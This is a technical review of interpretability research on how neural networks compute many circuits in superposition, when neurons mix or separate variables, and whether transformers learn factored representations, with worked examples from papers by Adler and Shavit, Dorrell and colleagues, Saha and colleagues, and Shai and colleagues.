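We want a large network with D neurons per layer to implement T small circuits, each with d neurons per layer. If each circuit had its own block of neurons, the network could hold D/d circuits, and we want T to be larger than that. At most z circuits are active on any one input, and every neuron of an inactive circuit should output zero.

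The construction copies each neuron of a small circuit onto S neurons in the large network. It divides each layer of the large network into d groups, one for each position in a small circuit, so that two neurons from the same circuit are never copied onto the same neuron. Within a group, any two circuits share at most one neuron. The assignment changes from layer to layer, so that a circuit does not repeatedly share neurons with the same other circuits.

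For each circuit t, an embedding matrix Eₜ writes the circuit's values onto its large neurons, and an unembedding matrix Uₜ recovers each value by averaging the S copies. If wₜ is the circuit's own weight matrix, the weight matrix of the large network is

W = E₁w₁U₁ + E₂w₂U₂ + … + E_T w_T U_T.

Each term reads one circuit's values from the previous layer, multiplies them by that circuit's weights and writes the results into the next layer. The ReLU then acts on the large network's neurons just as it would on the small circuits' neurons.

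Averaging limits the error when two active circuits overlap. Suppose five large neurons each hold a copy of the value 3, and another circuit adds 1 to one of them. The average is then 3.2, so the error is only a fifth of the added value.

### Noise from circuits that are switched off

An inactive circuit has no activations, but its weights remain in W. These weights cause no errors as long as the circuit's input is exactly zero, but that input is not exactly zero in practice.

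In the first layer, errors come only from overlap, because the designer can write the inputs into the network so that each circuit's first multiplication is exact. The active circuits' results then land on large neurons that inactive circuits also use. In any group, two circuits share a neuron with probability of about S²d/D, and sharing one shifts a circuit's average by 1/S of the other circuit's value. If the values are around 1, the mean squared leak from one circuit into another is therefore (S²d/D)(1/S²) = d/D. With z circuits active, an inactive circuit reads noise of about √(zd/D) where it should read zero.

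In the second layer, the inactive circuits' weights act on this noise. Each inactive circuit multiplies its false reading by its own weights and writes the result onto its large neurons, some of which an active circuit is using. One inactive circuit adds a squared error of about (zd/D)(d/D) to the active circuit. There are nearly T of them, so the typical error is

√(zT) · d/D.

This term does not arise when features are only stored, because an inactive feature adds nothing to the activation vector. In a computation over several layers, the weights of every circuit are always present, so the error depends on the total number of circuits as well as on how many are active. An experiment with a single layer of computation would not show this dependence.

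The noise would soon overwhelm the signal if it could also spread freely among the inactive circuits, because each layer would multiply it by about √(Td/D). This factor is greater than 1 whenever the circuits outnumber the separate blocks. To prevent this growth, each small circuit needs a threshold below which its neurons stay at zero. Noise then passes only through neurons that an active circuit has switched on, and the squared error grows in proportion to depth instead of exponentially. The first version of the construction, published in 2024, mistakenly allowed errors to grow too fast over several layers. A 2025 revision changed the embedding and corrected the calculation.

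### How many circuits fit

Suppose D = 1,000, d = 10 and z = 1. Separate blocks would hold 100 circuits with no error. If 400 circuits share the network, the typical error in the second layer is √400 × 10/1,000 = 0.2, or a fifth of the signal. With 10,000 circuits, the error is as large as the signal.

If the typical error may be at most ε, the formula gives

T ≤ ε²D²/(zd²).

The capacity is therefore about D²/(zd²), up to constants and logarithms. If every circuit must work on every permitted input, the capacity falls to about D²/(z²d²), again up to logarithms.

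Both formulas amount to counting weights. The circuits have Td² weights per layer in total and the network has D², so Td² must stay below D². A limit of this kind is unavoidable because the network's weights have to encode what every circuit does. The conclusion was the same in the 2024 version, and the correction did not change it.

Storing features requires far less width than computing with them. Doubling a layer's width squares the number of nearly perpendicular directions that a random construction guarantees, but only quadruples the number of circuits. A layer may therefore be able to represent millions of features without the network being able to perform millions of independent computations on them.

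Sharing weights fits more circuits than separate blocks only if ε²D²/(zd²) is larger than D/d, which means that D/d must exceed z/ε². For an error of 0.2, the layer has to be more than 25z times as wide as one circuit. In the example, it is 100 times as wide, so sharing fits four times as many circuits as separate blocks when one circuit is active at a time, but no more than separate blocks when four are active.

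### A hand-coded test

The construction was tested by writing the weights of such a network by hand. Each circuit held a point in the plane and an on/off indicator. While the indicator was on, every layer rotated the point by an angle specific to that circuit. Rotation alone would not have worked, because it turns a small false input into an equally small false output. The indicator added a threshold, using two ReLUs that together removed any error smaller than 0.25.

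The large network had 1,000 neurons per layer and each circuit had four, so it could have held 250 circuits in separate blocks. The designers put in 557, about 2.2 times as many. With one circuit active, the average circuit did better than guessing the mean for the first four of five rotations, and all 557 did so for the first two. With two active, the first rotation was the only one on which all 557 beat that baseline. With three active, at least one circuit failed to beat it even on the first rotation.

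The error formula worked while the noise was small. Once the noise in some indicators passed the threshold, inactive circuits began to switch on and add more noise, which switched on still more circuits. The designers called this a "seizure". Their predictions were reliable only when T(d/D)² was below about 0.004, which for this network means fewer than 250 circuits, too few to need shared weights. By the same figure, the reliable range would include cases where sharing is useful only if layers were more than 250 times as wide as a circuit.

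This was a general method applied to an arbitrary task without active error correction, and the designers knew of more efficient ways to rotate points. Still, the result casts doubt on whether superposition gives networks an enormous number of independent circuits without any drawback. The designers suspect that a language model such as GPT-2 may not have many more independent circuits than neurons. It could still store many facts, because facts overlap. For example, a single circuit could handle both "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The capital of France is", since both lead to "Paris".

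### Limits for pairwise ANDs

*On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (Adler and Shavit, 2024) proves limits for a simpler task. A network receives n on/off features, at most two of which are on, and has to compute N outputs. Each output is the AND of a specified pair of inputs, so it is on only if both are on.

The lower bound comes from counting. With 1,000 inputs there are 499,500 pairs, so it takes about 19 bits to specify one pair and about 189,000 bits to specify a list of 10,000. The weights must contain that information, because only they differ between a network for one list and a network for another. If each weight has 8 bits, a single square layer needs at least 154 neurons to handle every such list.

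In general, the weights need on the order of N log N bits to compute N ANDs. With a fixed number of square layers and a fixed number of bits per weight, this requires on the order of √(N log N) neurons, so m neurons can compute at most on the order of m²/log m ANDs. The bound has the same form if the network may fail on a fixed share of the relevant inputs, as long as that share is less than half.

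Adler and Shavit also build a network that comes close to this limit, with on the order of √N · log N neurons and N(log N)² weights. In the most common case, each AND has its own random set of neurons. Either input adds 1 to every neuron in the set, and a bias subtracts 1, so the neurons output 1 only if both inputs are on. False signals appear where the sets of different ANDs overlap. The network shrinks these signals by averaging over each set, then uses more ReLUs to remove what is left. Since the final outputs are exact, any number of these computations can follow one another without noise building up.

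Allowing v inputs to be on at once multiplies the number of neurons needed for the guarantee by a factor on the order of v · 2^v · log n. For v = 10, v · 2^v is already about 10,000. Shi and colleagues stress that the lower bound applies only to an architecture that must be able to compute any list, so one particular function may need far less. For instance, Kaarel Hänni and colleagues designed a layer from which a linear readout can recover the AND of every pair of n inputs. Even when the inputs are in superposition, the layer's width grows only as √n, up to logarithms, although there are about n²/2 pairs. This does not contradict the lower bound, because "every pair" is a short description, so the weights don't have to encode an arbitrary list.

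The embedding construction and Adler and Shavit's bounds involve different assumptions and tasks, but in both, the number of independent computations grows roughly as the square of the width, and so roughly in proportion to the number of weights.

### Why a single weight has no single meaning

If each small neuron in the example with 400 circuits has five copies, every large neuron serves 20 circuits. A weight between two large neurons serves a circuit only if the circuit uses both neurons, so each weight serves one circuit on average. If the assignments in successive layers are independent, about a quarter of the weights serve two or more circuits. Each of those weights stores only the sum of its circuits' contributions.

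Even a weight that serves one circuit has more than one effect, because it multiplies its input neuron's output, which any of the 20 circuits on that neuron may have produced. The weight carries a signal when its own circuit is active and noise when one of the other 19 is active instead. Measurements of the weight's effect over many inputs would therefore mix signal and noise.

The circuits are nonetheless separate. Subtracting the term EₜwₜUₜ from W removes circuit t and leaves the others working as before, with slightly less noise. This changes up to 2,500 of the million weights in the layer, most of them connected to neurons that other circuits use. Each input also activates a definite set of circuits. So a network can have separate parts even though, as Ramsey and colleagues observed, each weight serves many propositions and adding a proposition changes weights in many places.

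The network may still have lacked a separate part for each proposition. It correctly classified "Cats have legs" as true without being trained on it, and storing sixteen independent facts would not explain this. It seems to have learned something more general about cats and dogs, which would not require one part per proposition.

We know the circuits in this construction because we know every Eₜ and Uₜ. Someone with only W would have to find the circuits, and whether methods for splitting weights can do so is a separate question.

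### Do trained networks compute this way?

These constructions show what weights can do, but training may find different solutions. The most closely studied test case comes from *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun et al., 2025), which trained a network with only 50 neurons to output xᵢ + ReLU(xᵢ) for each of 100 sparse inputs xᵢ between −1 and 1. A residual connection, which adds a layer's input to its output, supplied the xᵢ terms, so the neurons had to compute the 100 ReLUs.

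The obvious solution is to use one neuron for each of 50 inputs and ignore the other 50. The trained network treated all the inputs alike and had a lower error than this solution, about 0.06 per active input against 0.083. It seemed to be computing 100 ReLUs with 50 neurons. But Braun and colleagues called this "compressed computation" and suspected that it might differ from computation in superposition, because the network's solution seemed to depend less on sparsity than they expected.

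*Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* (Bhagat, Molas-Medina et al., 2026) traced the advantage to the residual connection. The network writes its 100 inputs along random directions in a 1,000-dimensional space. These directions overlap slightly, so the residual connection returns each input with a little of the others mixed in. The neurons therefore have to produce ReLU(x) + Mx, where the matrix M corrects the mixing. By fitting part of Mx, the network can reduce its error without computing any more ReLUs.

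To test this, Bhagat and colleagues varied the size of M. When M was small, the advantage grew with its size. The advantage vanished at M = 0, even in a network first trained with mixing and then trained further without it. The neurons also read and wrote mainly along the 50 directions most prominent in M. This is strong evidence that the original network was not doing what it appeared to do, although Shi and colleagues note that the curves come from single training runs. Bhagat and colleagues did not fully work out the mechanism. A solution they built from M alone had a similar pattern of errors but performed worse than the trained network.

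Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) accepted this diagnosis in *Compressed Computation under L⁴ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* and changed the task by removing the residual connection, so that M = 0. With the usual squared error, the network still learned only half of the 100 ReLUs. When they trained it on the fourth power of the error instead, it learned all of them about equally well.

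The power to which the loss raises each error can determine whether it is better for outputs to share weights. Suppose a network can either make an error of 1 on 50 outputs and none on the other 50, or an error of 0.8 on all 100. The squared errors add up to 50 in the first case and 64 in the second, so it is better to ignore half the outputs. The fourth powers add up to 50 and about 41, so it is better to share.

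The new solution resembles the designed ones. Each input activates five to seven of the 50 neurons, each neuron serves 10 to 12 inputs, and the output weights compute each result from the same neurons its input activated. When Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim moved one input's activations onto another input's neurons, the largest output switched to the one for the second input in every pair they tested. Given the list of which neurons belong to which input, a description with only three adjustable numbers came within 13 percent of the trained network's error. Solutions without sharing had errors more than 25 times as large.

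Training can find computation in superposition, but whether it does depends on how error is measured. Raising the error to any tested power above 2, from 2.5 to 8, led to sharing. Language models minimize the negative log probability of the correct next token rather than a power of the error, so the result doesn't carry over to them directly. The network also has only one layer, so the noise that begins in a second layer never arises, and its outputs are about a fifth too small.

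Newgas (2025), in *Compressed Computation*, found a different kind of sharing in a network trained to compute the AND of all 4,950 pairs of 100 inputs, usually with 1,000 neurons and three inputs on at a time. Hänni and colleagues' design for this task connects each neuron to a small random subset of the inputs, but in the trained network every neuron had a substantial weight from every input and contributed to every output. Most of the weights were close to one of two values, such as 0.1 and −0.25, in no apparent order.

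For any pair of inputs, the neurons fall into four groups, according to whether each of the two weights is positive or negative. If we ignore the other inputs and add a bias of 0.05, the groups respond as follows:

| First input | Second input | (+, +) | (+, −) | (−, +) | (−, −) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.15 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 |
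| 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Adding the (+, +) and (−, −) columns, subtracting the other two and multiplying by 4 gives 0, 0, 0 and 1, which is the AND. Each pair of inputs divides the same neurons into four groups differently, and combining the groups in other ways gives other logical operations. The other inputs add noise, which the readout reduces by averaging over the many neurons in each group. The network spread its computation this way even when it had 4,950 neurons, enough for each AND to have its own. When ten or more inputs were on, it often used cruder solutions instead, such as roughly adding the two inputs.

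Newgas argues that the dense circuit is less noisy than the sparse design at these sizes. The sparse design is sparse only in very wide networks, because it connects each neuron to a fraction (log n)²/√m of the inputs. For n = 100 inputs and m = 1,000 neurons, that fraction is about two-thirds.

Depth may favour sparser connections. Newgas's network has one layer of ReLUs and receives clean inputs, whereas circuits in later layers receive noisy ones, and every connection that lets in a signal also lets in noise. In preliminary experiments, one of the designers of the embedding construction found that circuits in a one-layer network connected sparsely to its neurons only when the inputs were noisy. If that holds more widely, circuits in deep networks would each use a limited set of neurons, which should make them easier to find.

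Detecting such computations in a language model is difficult because a result can be readable from the model's activations even if the model doesn't use it. According to Shi and colleagues, Hänni and colleagues proved that a linear readout can recover the AND of every pair of inputs from suitable random, untrained layers. Reading an AND from a model's activations therefore doesn't show that the model learned to compute it. Showing that requires an intervention, such as changing the value and checking whether activations in later layers change.

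## When neurons line up with the world's variables and when they mix

A neuron can respond to several unrelated variables even in a layer with more neurons than variables. Superposition can't explain this mixing, because the layer has enough dimensions to give every variable its own. The mixing occurs partly because some layers work equally well however their axes are rotated.

### Rotating a layer

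Suppose a linear layer holds two variables, a and b, in two neurons. If we rotate the layer by 45 degrees, the neurons hold (a + b)/√2 and (b − a)/√2, and the next layer can undo the rotation. *Why Geometric Continuity Emerges in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) writes this as W₂W₁ = (W₂Rᵀ)(RW₁), which is true for any rotation matrix R because RᵀR is the identity. With a hundred variables, a typical rotation spreads each of them over all hundred neurons.

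A rotation preserves lengths and angles, so the sum of the squared weights stays the same, and ordinary weight decay doesn't favor having one variable per neuron. Other invertible matrices, such as the one that mixed the room temperatures, can stretch the weights, so weight decay penalizes some layouts more than others. Whittington and Dorrell (2026) point out in *How much neuroscience does a neuroscientist need to know?* that penalties other than weight decay do distinguish between rotated layouts. For the two-neuron layer, the absolute values of the incoming weights add up to 2 when the variables are separate and to about 2.8 after the rotation.

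Rotating a representation can make every neuron polysemantic, meaning that each responds to several unrelated features. But rotation preserves angles, so perpendicular feature directions stay perpendicular. Shi and colleagues therefore define superposition by the feature directions, not by what individual neurons respond to.

With a ReLU, the representation can no longer be rotated freely, because rotation can change which information the ReLU discards. For example, if a = 1 and b = −1, a ReLU layer with one neuron for each variable outputs (1, 0). In the rotated layer, the neurons receive 0 and −√2 and output (0, 0), which is also the output when both variables are zero, so no later layer can recover the difference.

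*Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) lists the changes that preserve a network's outputs when each neuron applies its own nonlinear function. Apart from special cases such as duplicate neurons, one can reorder the neurons or, if the nonlinear function is odd (f(−x) = −f(x), as with tanh), flip the signs of a neuron's incoming and outgoing weights. Neither change mixes two variables.

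The nonlinearity therefore makes the neurons' own axes special, but a layout that mixes variables may still work better or cost less.

### The cost of staying positive

Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues (2024), in *Range, Not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations*, worked out which layout costs less in a simple case. Their network is a linear autoencoder, which encodes variables s₁, s₂, … in a layer of neurons and then reproduces them:

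z = W_in s + b_in, s = W_out z + b_out.

Dorrell and colleagues look for the lowest-energy network that has more neurons than variables, reproduces the variables exactly, and has no negative activations in z. They define energy as the average sum of the squared activations plus λ times the sum of the squared weights. The ban on negative activations and the energy measure come from biology, since neurons cannot fire at a negative rate and firing uses energy. In machine learning, ReLU and weight decay play similar roles.

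Compare a mixed neuron with two separate neurons that could replace it:

z = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + b

z′ = w₁s₁ + b′ and z″ = w₂s₂ + b″.

Suppose both variables have an average of zero and are uncorrelated. Writing ⟨ ⟩ for an average over the data, the mixed neuron's average squared activation is

w₁²⟨s₁²⟩ + w₂²⟨s₂²⟩ + b²,

because the cross terms average to zero. The two separate neurons together cost the same first two terms plus b′² + b″². Mixing therefore saves energy exactly when

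b² < b′² + b″².

Each bias has to be just large enough to keep its neuron from going negative. A separate neuron's bias therefore depends on the lowest value of one variable, while the mixed neuron's bias depends on the lowest value of the weighted sum. If both terms in the sum can be at their lowest at the same time, then b = b′ + b″, and b² is larger than b′² + b″² because b′ and b″ are positive. If the terms are never low together, a smaller b is enough.

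Suppose both variables range from −1 to 1 and both weights are 1, so that b′ = b″ = 1. The squared biases of the two separate neurons then add up to 2. If all four corners of the range occur, including (−1, −1), the mixed neuron needs a bias of 2, whose square is 4, so separation is better. If only one variable is nonzero at a time, the sum of the variables never falls below −1. The mixed neuron then needs a bias of only 1, whose square is 1, so mixing is better.

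A single mixed neuron can't return both variables, but a pair can. If we rotate the separate code by 45 degrees and give each neuron the smallest bias that keeps it positive, the average squared activations add up as follows:

| Combinations that occur, all equally often | Separate neurons | Mixed neurons |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1), (−1, −1) | 4 | 6 |
| (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1), (0, −1) | 3 | 2 |

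The variables are uncorrelated in both rows, so correlation can't account for the difference.

In the lower row, sharing neurons reduces the penalty because the variables can move in either direction from their usual value, so the result doesn't extend to all features that are rarely active together. A neuron that adds two on/off features needs no bias, since its lowest value is already zero. When both features are on, it outputs 2 and incurs a penalty of 4, while two separate neurons would incur 1 each. For rare on/off features, using separate neurons never increases the penalty, as long as there are enough neurons.

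### The full condition

The general result covers any number of variables, correlated or not. Dorrell and colleagues subtract each variable's average and, where necessary, flip its sign so that its lowest value is no farther from zero than its highest. The lowest-energy network then has at most one variable per neuron if and only if

(min Σ wⱼsⱼ)² + Σ wⱼwₖ⟨sⱼsₖ⟩ > Σ (wⱼ min sⱼ)²

for every set of weights w that mixes at least two variables. Each minimum is over the data, and the middle sum runs over all pairs of different variables, counting each pair in both orders. The inequality compares the biases as before and adds a correction for correlation.

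If the inequality fails for even one set of weights, the best network has neurons that mix variables. One can move a little of each variable's activity from the separate neurons to a new, weakly active neuron that mixes the variables in the proportions that violate the inequality. This lowers the activation penalty and, if the change is small enough, barely affects the weight penalty.

The constant λ does not appear in the condition, so the result is the same however heavily training penalizes weights. Let uⱼ be the vector of weights by which variable j enters the layer. If the lengths of these vectors are fixed, the squared incoming weights always sum to Σ|uⱼ|². The squared outgoing weights sum to at least Σ 1/|uⱼ|², and they reach this minimum when the vectors are perpendicular. The vectors are perpendicular when each variable has its own neurons, and they stay perpendicular under any rotation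 of that layout. The weight penalty is therefore the same for all these layouts, and the choice among them depends on the activations.

With two variables, the condition can be checked by plotting every data point and imagining a rubber band stretched around them all. Separate neurons are best if the band encloses a certain ellipse, which depends only on the variables' lowest values and their correlation. For both rows of the table, the ellipse is a circle of radius 1. The square with corners at (±1, ±1) encloses the circle, while the diamond with corners at (±1, 0) and (0, ±1) cuts through it. If we trim all four corners of the square equally, separation remains best until the largest value of |s₁| + |s₂| has fallen from 2 to about 1.41. Dorrell and colleagues constructed a dataset in which removing a single point left part of the ellipse outside the band, and the best network became mixed.

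Earlier work had shown that statistically independent variables get separate neurons. Independence guarantees that every combination of extreme values occurs, but correlated variables can also produce every combination. Suppose (1, 1) and (−1, −1) make up 98 percent of the data, and (1, −1) and (−1, 1) share the remaining 2 percent. The variables then have a correlation of 0.96, yet separate neurons are still best. Whether variables get separate neurons depends mainly on the range of joint values, and much less on how often each combination occurs.

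The best code for Simon's building could therefore either separate the room temperatures or mix them. Suppose two rooms range from 10 to 30 degrees and average 20. If all four combinations of extremes can occur, the best code of this kind keeps the two temperatures separate. If heat leaks through the wall so that the rooms are usually warm together and never more than 14 degrees apart, the best code mixes them. Weak coupling makes it more likely that one room is sometimes hot while the other is cold, but which combinations occur also depends on the weather and the heating.

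### Testing the theory in networks and rats

Dorrell and colleagues tested the idea in nonlinear networks, which the proof does not cover. In one experiment, each image was nine by nine pixels, divided into nine regions, with a single pixel lit. They trained a network with 25 hidden ReLU neurons to output the region containing the lit pixel ("where") and the pixel's position within that region ("what"), each as a number from 1 to 9. The training penalized large weights and large activations.

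When all 81 combinations of "what" and "where" occurred, one group of hidden neurons responded to "what" and another to "where". Without the ReLU and the energy penalties, the neurons responded to both. Dorrell and colleagues also removed combinations from one corner of the range, such as those in which both numbers were low. Removing one combination did not make neurons mix the two variables, but removing more did. Removing combinations along the diagonal, or repeating some to create a correlation, caused much less mixing for the same amount of statistical dependence.

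The theory may also explain why two experiments on rats gave different results. Both studied grid cells, neurons in the brain's entorhinal cortex that fire at regularly spaced locations as an animal moves around. In one experiment, the cells' firing pattern shifted towards places where the rats found food, so the cells seemed to mix location with reward. In the other, they continued to represent location alone. Rewards in the first experiment stayed in fixed places all day, which made many combinations of location and reward impossible. The second experiment also had periods when rewards appeared at random places. Dorrell and colleagues simulated both arrangements with recurrent networks, whose neurons feed back into one another over time. Location and reward stayed separate as long as some of the simulated rooms had randomly placed rewards, and mixed when none did.

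Some neurons may only appear to mix variables because the researcher's list of variables is incomplete. Dorrell and colleagues trained a network to track three objects whose positions were correlated, and each neuron tracked only one. But if a researcher knew about only two of the objects, the neurons tracking the third would seem to respond to the other two. Anyone who interprets a language model faces the same risk, since nobody has a full list of its variables.

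The biggest limitation of the theory is that it requires the network to reproduce its variables exactly, so even a very rare combination of values counts in full. Dorrell and colleagues simulated data with four corners, one of which occurred only 1 percent of the time. The network separated the variables when errors were heavily penalized, but when the penalty was lower, it mixed them and got the rare corner wrong. The example with a correlation of 0.96 would be just as sensitive to how heavily errors are penalized. The exact condition also applies only to variables that are single numbers and to squared activation penalties, although having every combination of values in the data is enough for separation more generally.

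The condition also assumes that the network receives the variables unmixed. *Convex Efficient Coding* (Dorrell, Latham and Whittington, 2026) extends it to inputs that are linear mixtures of the variables, as pixels are mixtures of the light from several sources. If two variables affect the input in similar ways, weight decay pushes the network to encode them in similar directions. This can change whether the best network mixes or separates them.

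### Mixing by accident

These results all concern the best possible network, but training may not reach it. In *What Causes Polysemanticity?*, Lecomte et al. show that neurons can become polysemantic by chance, even when there are enough of them for each feature to have its own. This incidental polysemanticity arises when random initial weights happen to favour the same neuron for two features and training strengthens the overlap.

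The simplest example is a network like Elhage and colleagues' toy model, but with at least as many neurons as features. One feature is active at a time, and training penalizes activations in proportion to their absolute values. Each feature starts with small random weights to all the neurons. Fitting the data increases these weights in proportion to their size, while the penalty reduces them all by the same amount. Weights above a threshold therefore grow and the rest shrink, until a single neuron represents the feature.

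Two features have a 1 in m chance of starting with their largest weights on the same neuron. If those weights have the same sign, each feature also activates the other's output, and the resulting error drives one of them away. If the signs are opposite, the output ReLU removes the interference, so nothing pushes the features apart. About half of the collisions are of this harmless kind. Since there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs of features, the expected number of polysemantic neurons is about

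n(n − 1)/2 × 1/(2m) ≈ n²/(4m).

For 256 features, the expected number is 64 with 256 neurons and 4 with 4,096. Simulations over that range agreed with the formula fairly closely. Reducing the expected number to one would take 16,384 neurons, or 64 per feature.

A neuron of this kind computes f₁ − f₂, as does a single neuron that two rare features share in superposition. We can't tell from the neuron alone whether the network had too few neurons for its features or just an unlucky initialization.

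It is unclear how common this is in real networks, because the example depends on features never being active together. If they were sometimes active together, training could reduce the resulting error by separating them. The example also depends on the penalty, because the hidden layer is linear and could otherwise rotate freely, so the assignment of features to neurons would mean little. Lecomte et al. found that noise in the neurons can also produce incidental polysemanticity.

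Because random initialization can mix features, changing the initialization might keep them apart. *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models* (2022) reports that starting with negative biases led small networks to form more neurons that respond to a single feature. These networks had about as many such neurons as the best networks trained with an activation penalty, and lower error on the task. The penalty was harder to use because a strong one damaged performance and a weak one left more polysemantic neurons.

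### Modules that no single neuron shows

A layer with mixed neurons may still keep its functions in separate directions. *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* (Saha, Bergen and Khosla, 2026) distinguishes three levels of modularity. Unit-level modularity means that two functions use different neurons. Orthogonal modularity means that they use different axes after some rotation of the layer. Linear modularity means that they use different axes after some invertible linear map that does not stretch some directions too much more than others. Each level includes the previous one, because reordering neurons is a special case of rotating them, and a rotation is a special case of such a map.

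The last two levels differ in whether the map must preserve angles. If one function uses the direction (1, 0) and another uses (1, 1), no rotation can put them on separate axes, because rotation preserves the 45-degree angle between them. A map that also changes angles can.

To test for modularity, Saha and colleagues transform the activations and divide the result into a block for function A, a block for function B and a remainder. They set one block to zero, reverse the transformation and run the rest of the network. If the functions are separate, removing either function's block should damage only that function. Neuropsychologists call this pattern a double dissociation and look for it in patients with brain injuries.

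The dissociation score is the smaller of the two intended losses in accuracy minus the larger of the two unintended ones, or zero if the difference is negative. Suppose removing A's block lowers accuracy by 60 percentage points on A and 5 on B, while removing B's block lowers it by 50 on B and 10 on A. The score is then 0.50 − 0.10 = 0.40.

Saha and colleagues applied the test to recurrent networks of 256 neurons, each trained on eleven tasks modelled on laboratory experiments. They compared two tasks with little in common. One required the network to respond in the direction opposite to a stimulus, and the other to report which of two stimuli was stronger. Some networks used softplus, a smooth version of ReLU whose output is always positive, and others used tanh:

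| Level of modularity | Score with softplus | Score with tanh |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons, ranked by how much each varies in each task | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| After a rotation | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| After a general linear map | 0.70 | 0.47 |

The tasks were partly separate in the tanh networks, but in directions that did not match the neurons. Earlier researchers had concluded that tanh networks were not modular because they saw few specialized neurons. The zero in the table is consistent with that observation, and searching for a better division of the neurons raised it only to 0.08.

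The tanh result also shows that losing rotational freedom isn't enough to make neurons line up with variables. Like a ReLU network, a tanh network can't rotate its layers freely, but its neurons still mixed variables. This would fit Dorrell and colleagues' account, in which mixing is penalized only because activations have to stay positive. A tanh neuron can go negative, so it doesn't need a larger bias to hold two variables. However, comparing tanh with ReLU doesn't isolate that cause.

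Saha and colleagues tested whether a flexible enough map could produce a dissociation in any network. In ten tanh networks that received both motion and colour and judged whichever one a cue indicated, dissociation scores were near zero for neurons and rotations but averaged 0.26 for general linear maps. Random maps that stretched the space by the same amounts scored 0.001, and maps fitted to shuffled answers scored 0.01. Among the eleven tasks, pairs that shared most of their computation never scored above about 0.05, even with the most favourable settings. The maps therefore seem to reveal separations that already exist.

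The motion and colour networks also show why the test removes activity instead of only reading it. Saha and colleagues could predict the strength of the motion from activity along a single direction, explaining 77 percent of its variance. Yet deleting that direction changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point. Deleting a block of 15 dimensions reduced accuracy on motion by about 39 points and on colour by less than 4.

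Finding these blocks required supervision. Saha and colleagues chose two functions in advance and trained each map, together with simple readouts, so that each block contained enough information for its own task. The method can confirm that two known functions are separate, but it can't find unknown ones. They also report separate subspaces in vision and language models. In those models, they measured which inputs each block represents similarly but did not remove anything.

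### Separate wiring does not guarantee separate functions

Béna and Goodman tested whether separate groups of neurons produce separate functions. *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization* (Béna and Goodman, 2021) describes a network made of two modules, with dense connections inside each and a limited number between them. Each module sees an image of a different handwritten digit. The network has to name one of the digits if both are odd or both are even, and the other digit if one is odd and the other even. Each module could recognize its own digit and send the other only one bit, indicating whether that digit is odd or even.

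If p is the fraction of possible connections between the modules that are present, a standard measure of structural modularity is

Q = (1 − p) / (2(1 + p)).

The modularity measure Q is 0 when every connection between the modules is present and approaches its maximum of 0.5 as those connections are removed. Béna and Goodman measured specialization in three ways, including how well each module's activity could identify each digit. On two of the measures, specialization began to rise only when Q exceeded 0.49, where fewer than 1 percent of the connections between the modules were present. At Q = 0.35, with about 18 percent of the connections present, the modules could have little or no specialization. A network's wiring can therefore look nearly decomposable even when both modules do much the same work.

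A later study, *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints* (Béna and Goodman, 2025), found only weak specialization at Q above 0.4 in modules of 25 neurons. Specialization also required separable tasks in the environment. When the two digits were strongly correlated, the modules did not specialize, because one digit already carried much of the information about the other. Separate inputs also encouraged specialization. When both modules received both digits, they specialized mainly if each module was too small to recognize both.

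Specialization also changed over time. When the modules had many connections between them, it fell as soon as they began to communicate. It kept falling when the images were noisy and each moment brought new information. A module that is specialized at one step may not be at the next, so a single label for what it does can be wrong.

In Béna and Goodman's networks, scarce neurons and connections favoured separation, whereas in superposition a shortage of dimensions leads features to share them. Two large, well-connected modules can both recognize both digits, but a shortage leaves too little capacity for this duplication. A narrow layer with thousands of rare features has no duplication to remove, so it must either share dimensions among features or leave some features out.

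## Evidence that transformers separate independent parts of their data

A network can mix variables that are separate in the world because it has too few neurons, because keeping activations positive incurs a penalty, or by chance. Yet transformers sometimes keep such variables apart, even though their training objective doesn't require it. The best evidence comes from *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026), in which Shai and colleagues trained transformers on data with five independent parts. They calculated beforehand what the activations would look like if a network tracked each part separately, then compared this prediction with the trained networks' activations.

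A factored representation gives each independent part of the world its own subspace of the activations, such as a plane within a hundred-dimensional space. Shai and colleagues' "factored world hypothesis" is that transformers learn such representations, with the subspaces perpendicular to one another.

### Five processes behind one token

Each part of the data was a small random process with a hidden state. Three of the five parts were copies of a process called Mess3, which has three states, A, B and C. At each step, the process stays in its current state with probability 0.7 or moves to each of the other two with probability 0.15. It then emits one of three symbols, a, b or c. The symbol matches the state with probability 0.6, and each of the other two symbols has probability 0.2.

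The other two processes, called Bloch Walks, come from quantum physics and emit one of four symbols. A list of three numbers is enough to predict a Bloch Walk, as it is for Mess3, but no finite set of hidden states can generate one.

The five processes ran in parallel, and at each step Shai and colleagues combined the five symbols into a single token. There are 3 × 3 × 3 × 4 × 4 = 432 combinations, so the network's input was a sequence of numbers from 0 to 431. Nothing indicated that token 287, for example, stood for five symbols, or that it shared one of them with token 14. The network was trained only to predict the next token.

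### What a predictor has to track

The symbols are unreliable evidence about the hidden states, so the best a predictor can do is assign a probability to each state and update the probabilities after each symbol. Together, they are its belief.

Suppose a predictor of one Mess3 process starts with a probability of 1/3 for each state and then sees the symbol a. Its belief becomes (0.6, 0.2, 0.2). The process may then change state, which shifts the belief to (0.48, 0.26, 0.26). If the next symbol is b, multiplying these probabilities by 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2 and rescaling them to sum to 1 gives about (0.32, 0.51, 0.17). Any two histories that lead to the same belief also lead to the same predictions, so a perfect predictor only needs to store its current belief.

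Since the three probabilities add up to 1, two of them determine the third. A belief about Mess3 is therefore a point in a triangle, where each corner represents certainty about a different state. For a Bloch Walk, the belief is a point in a disk, which also has two dimensions.

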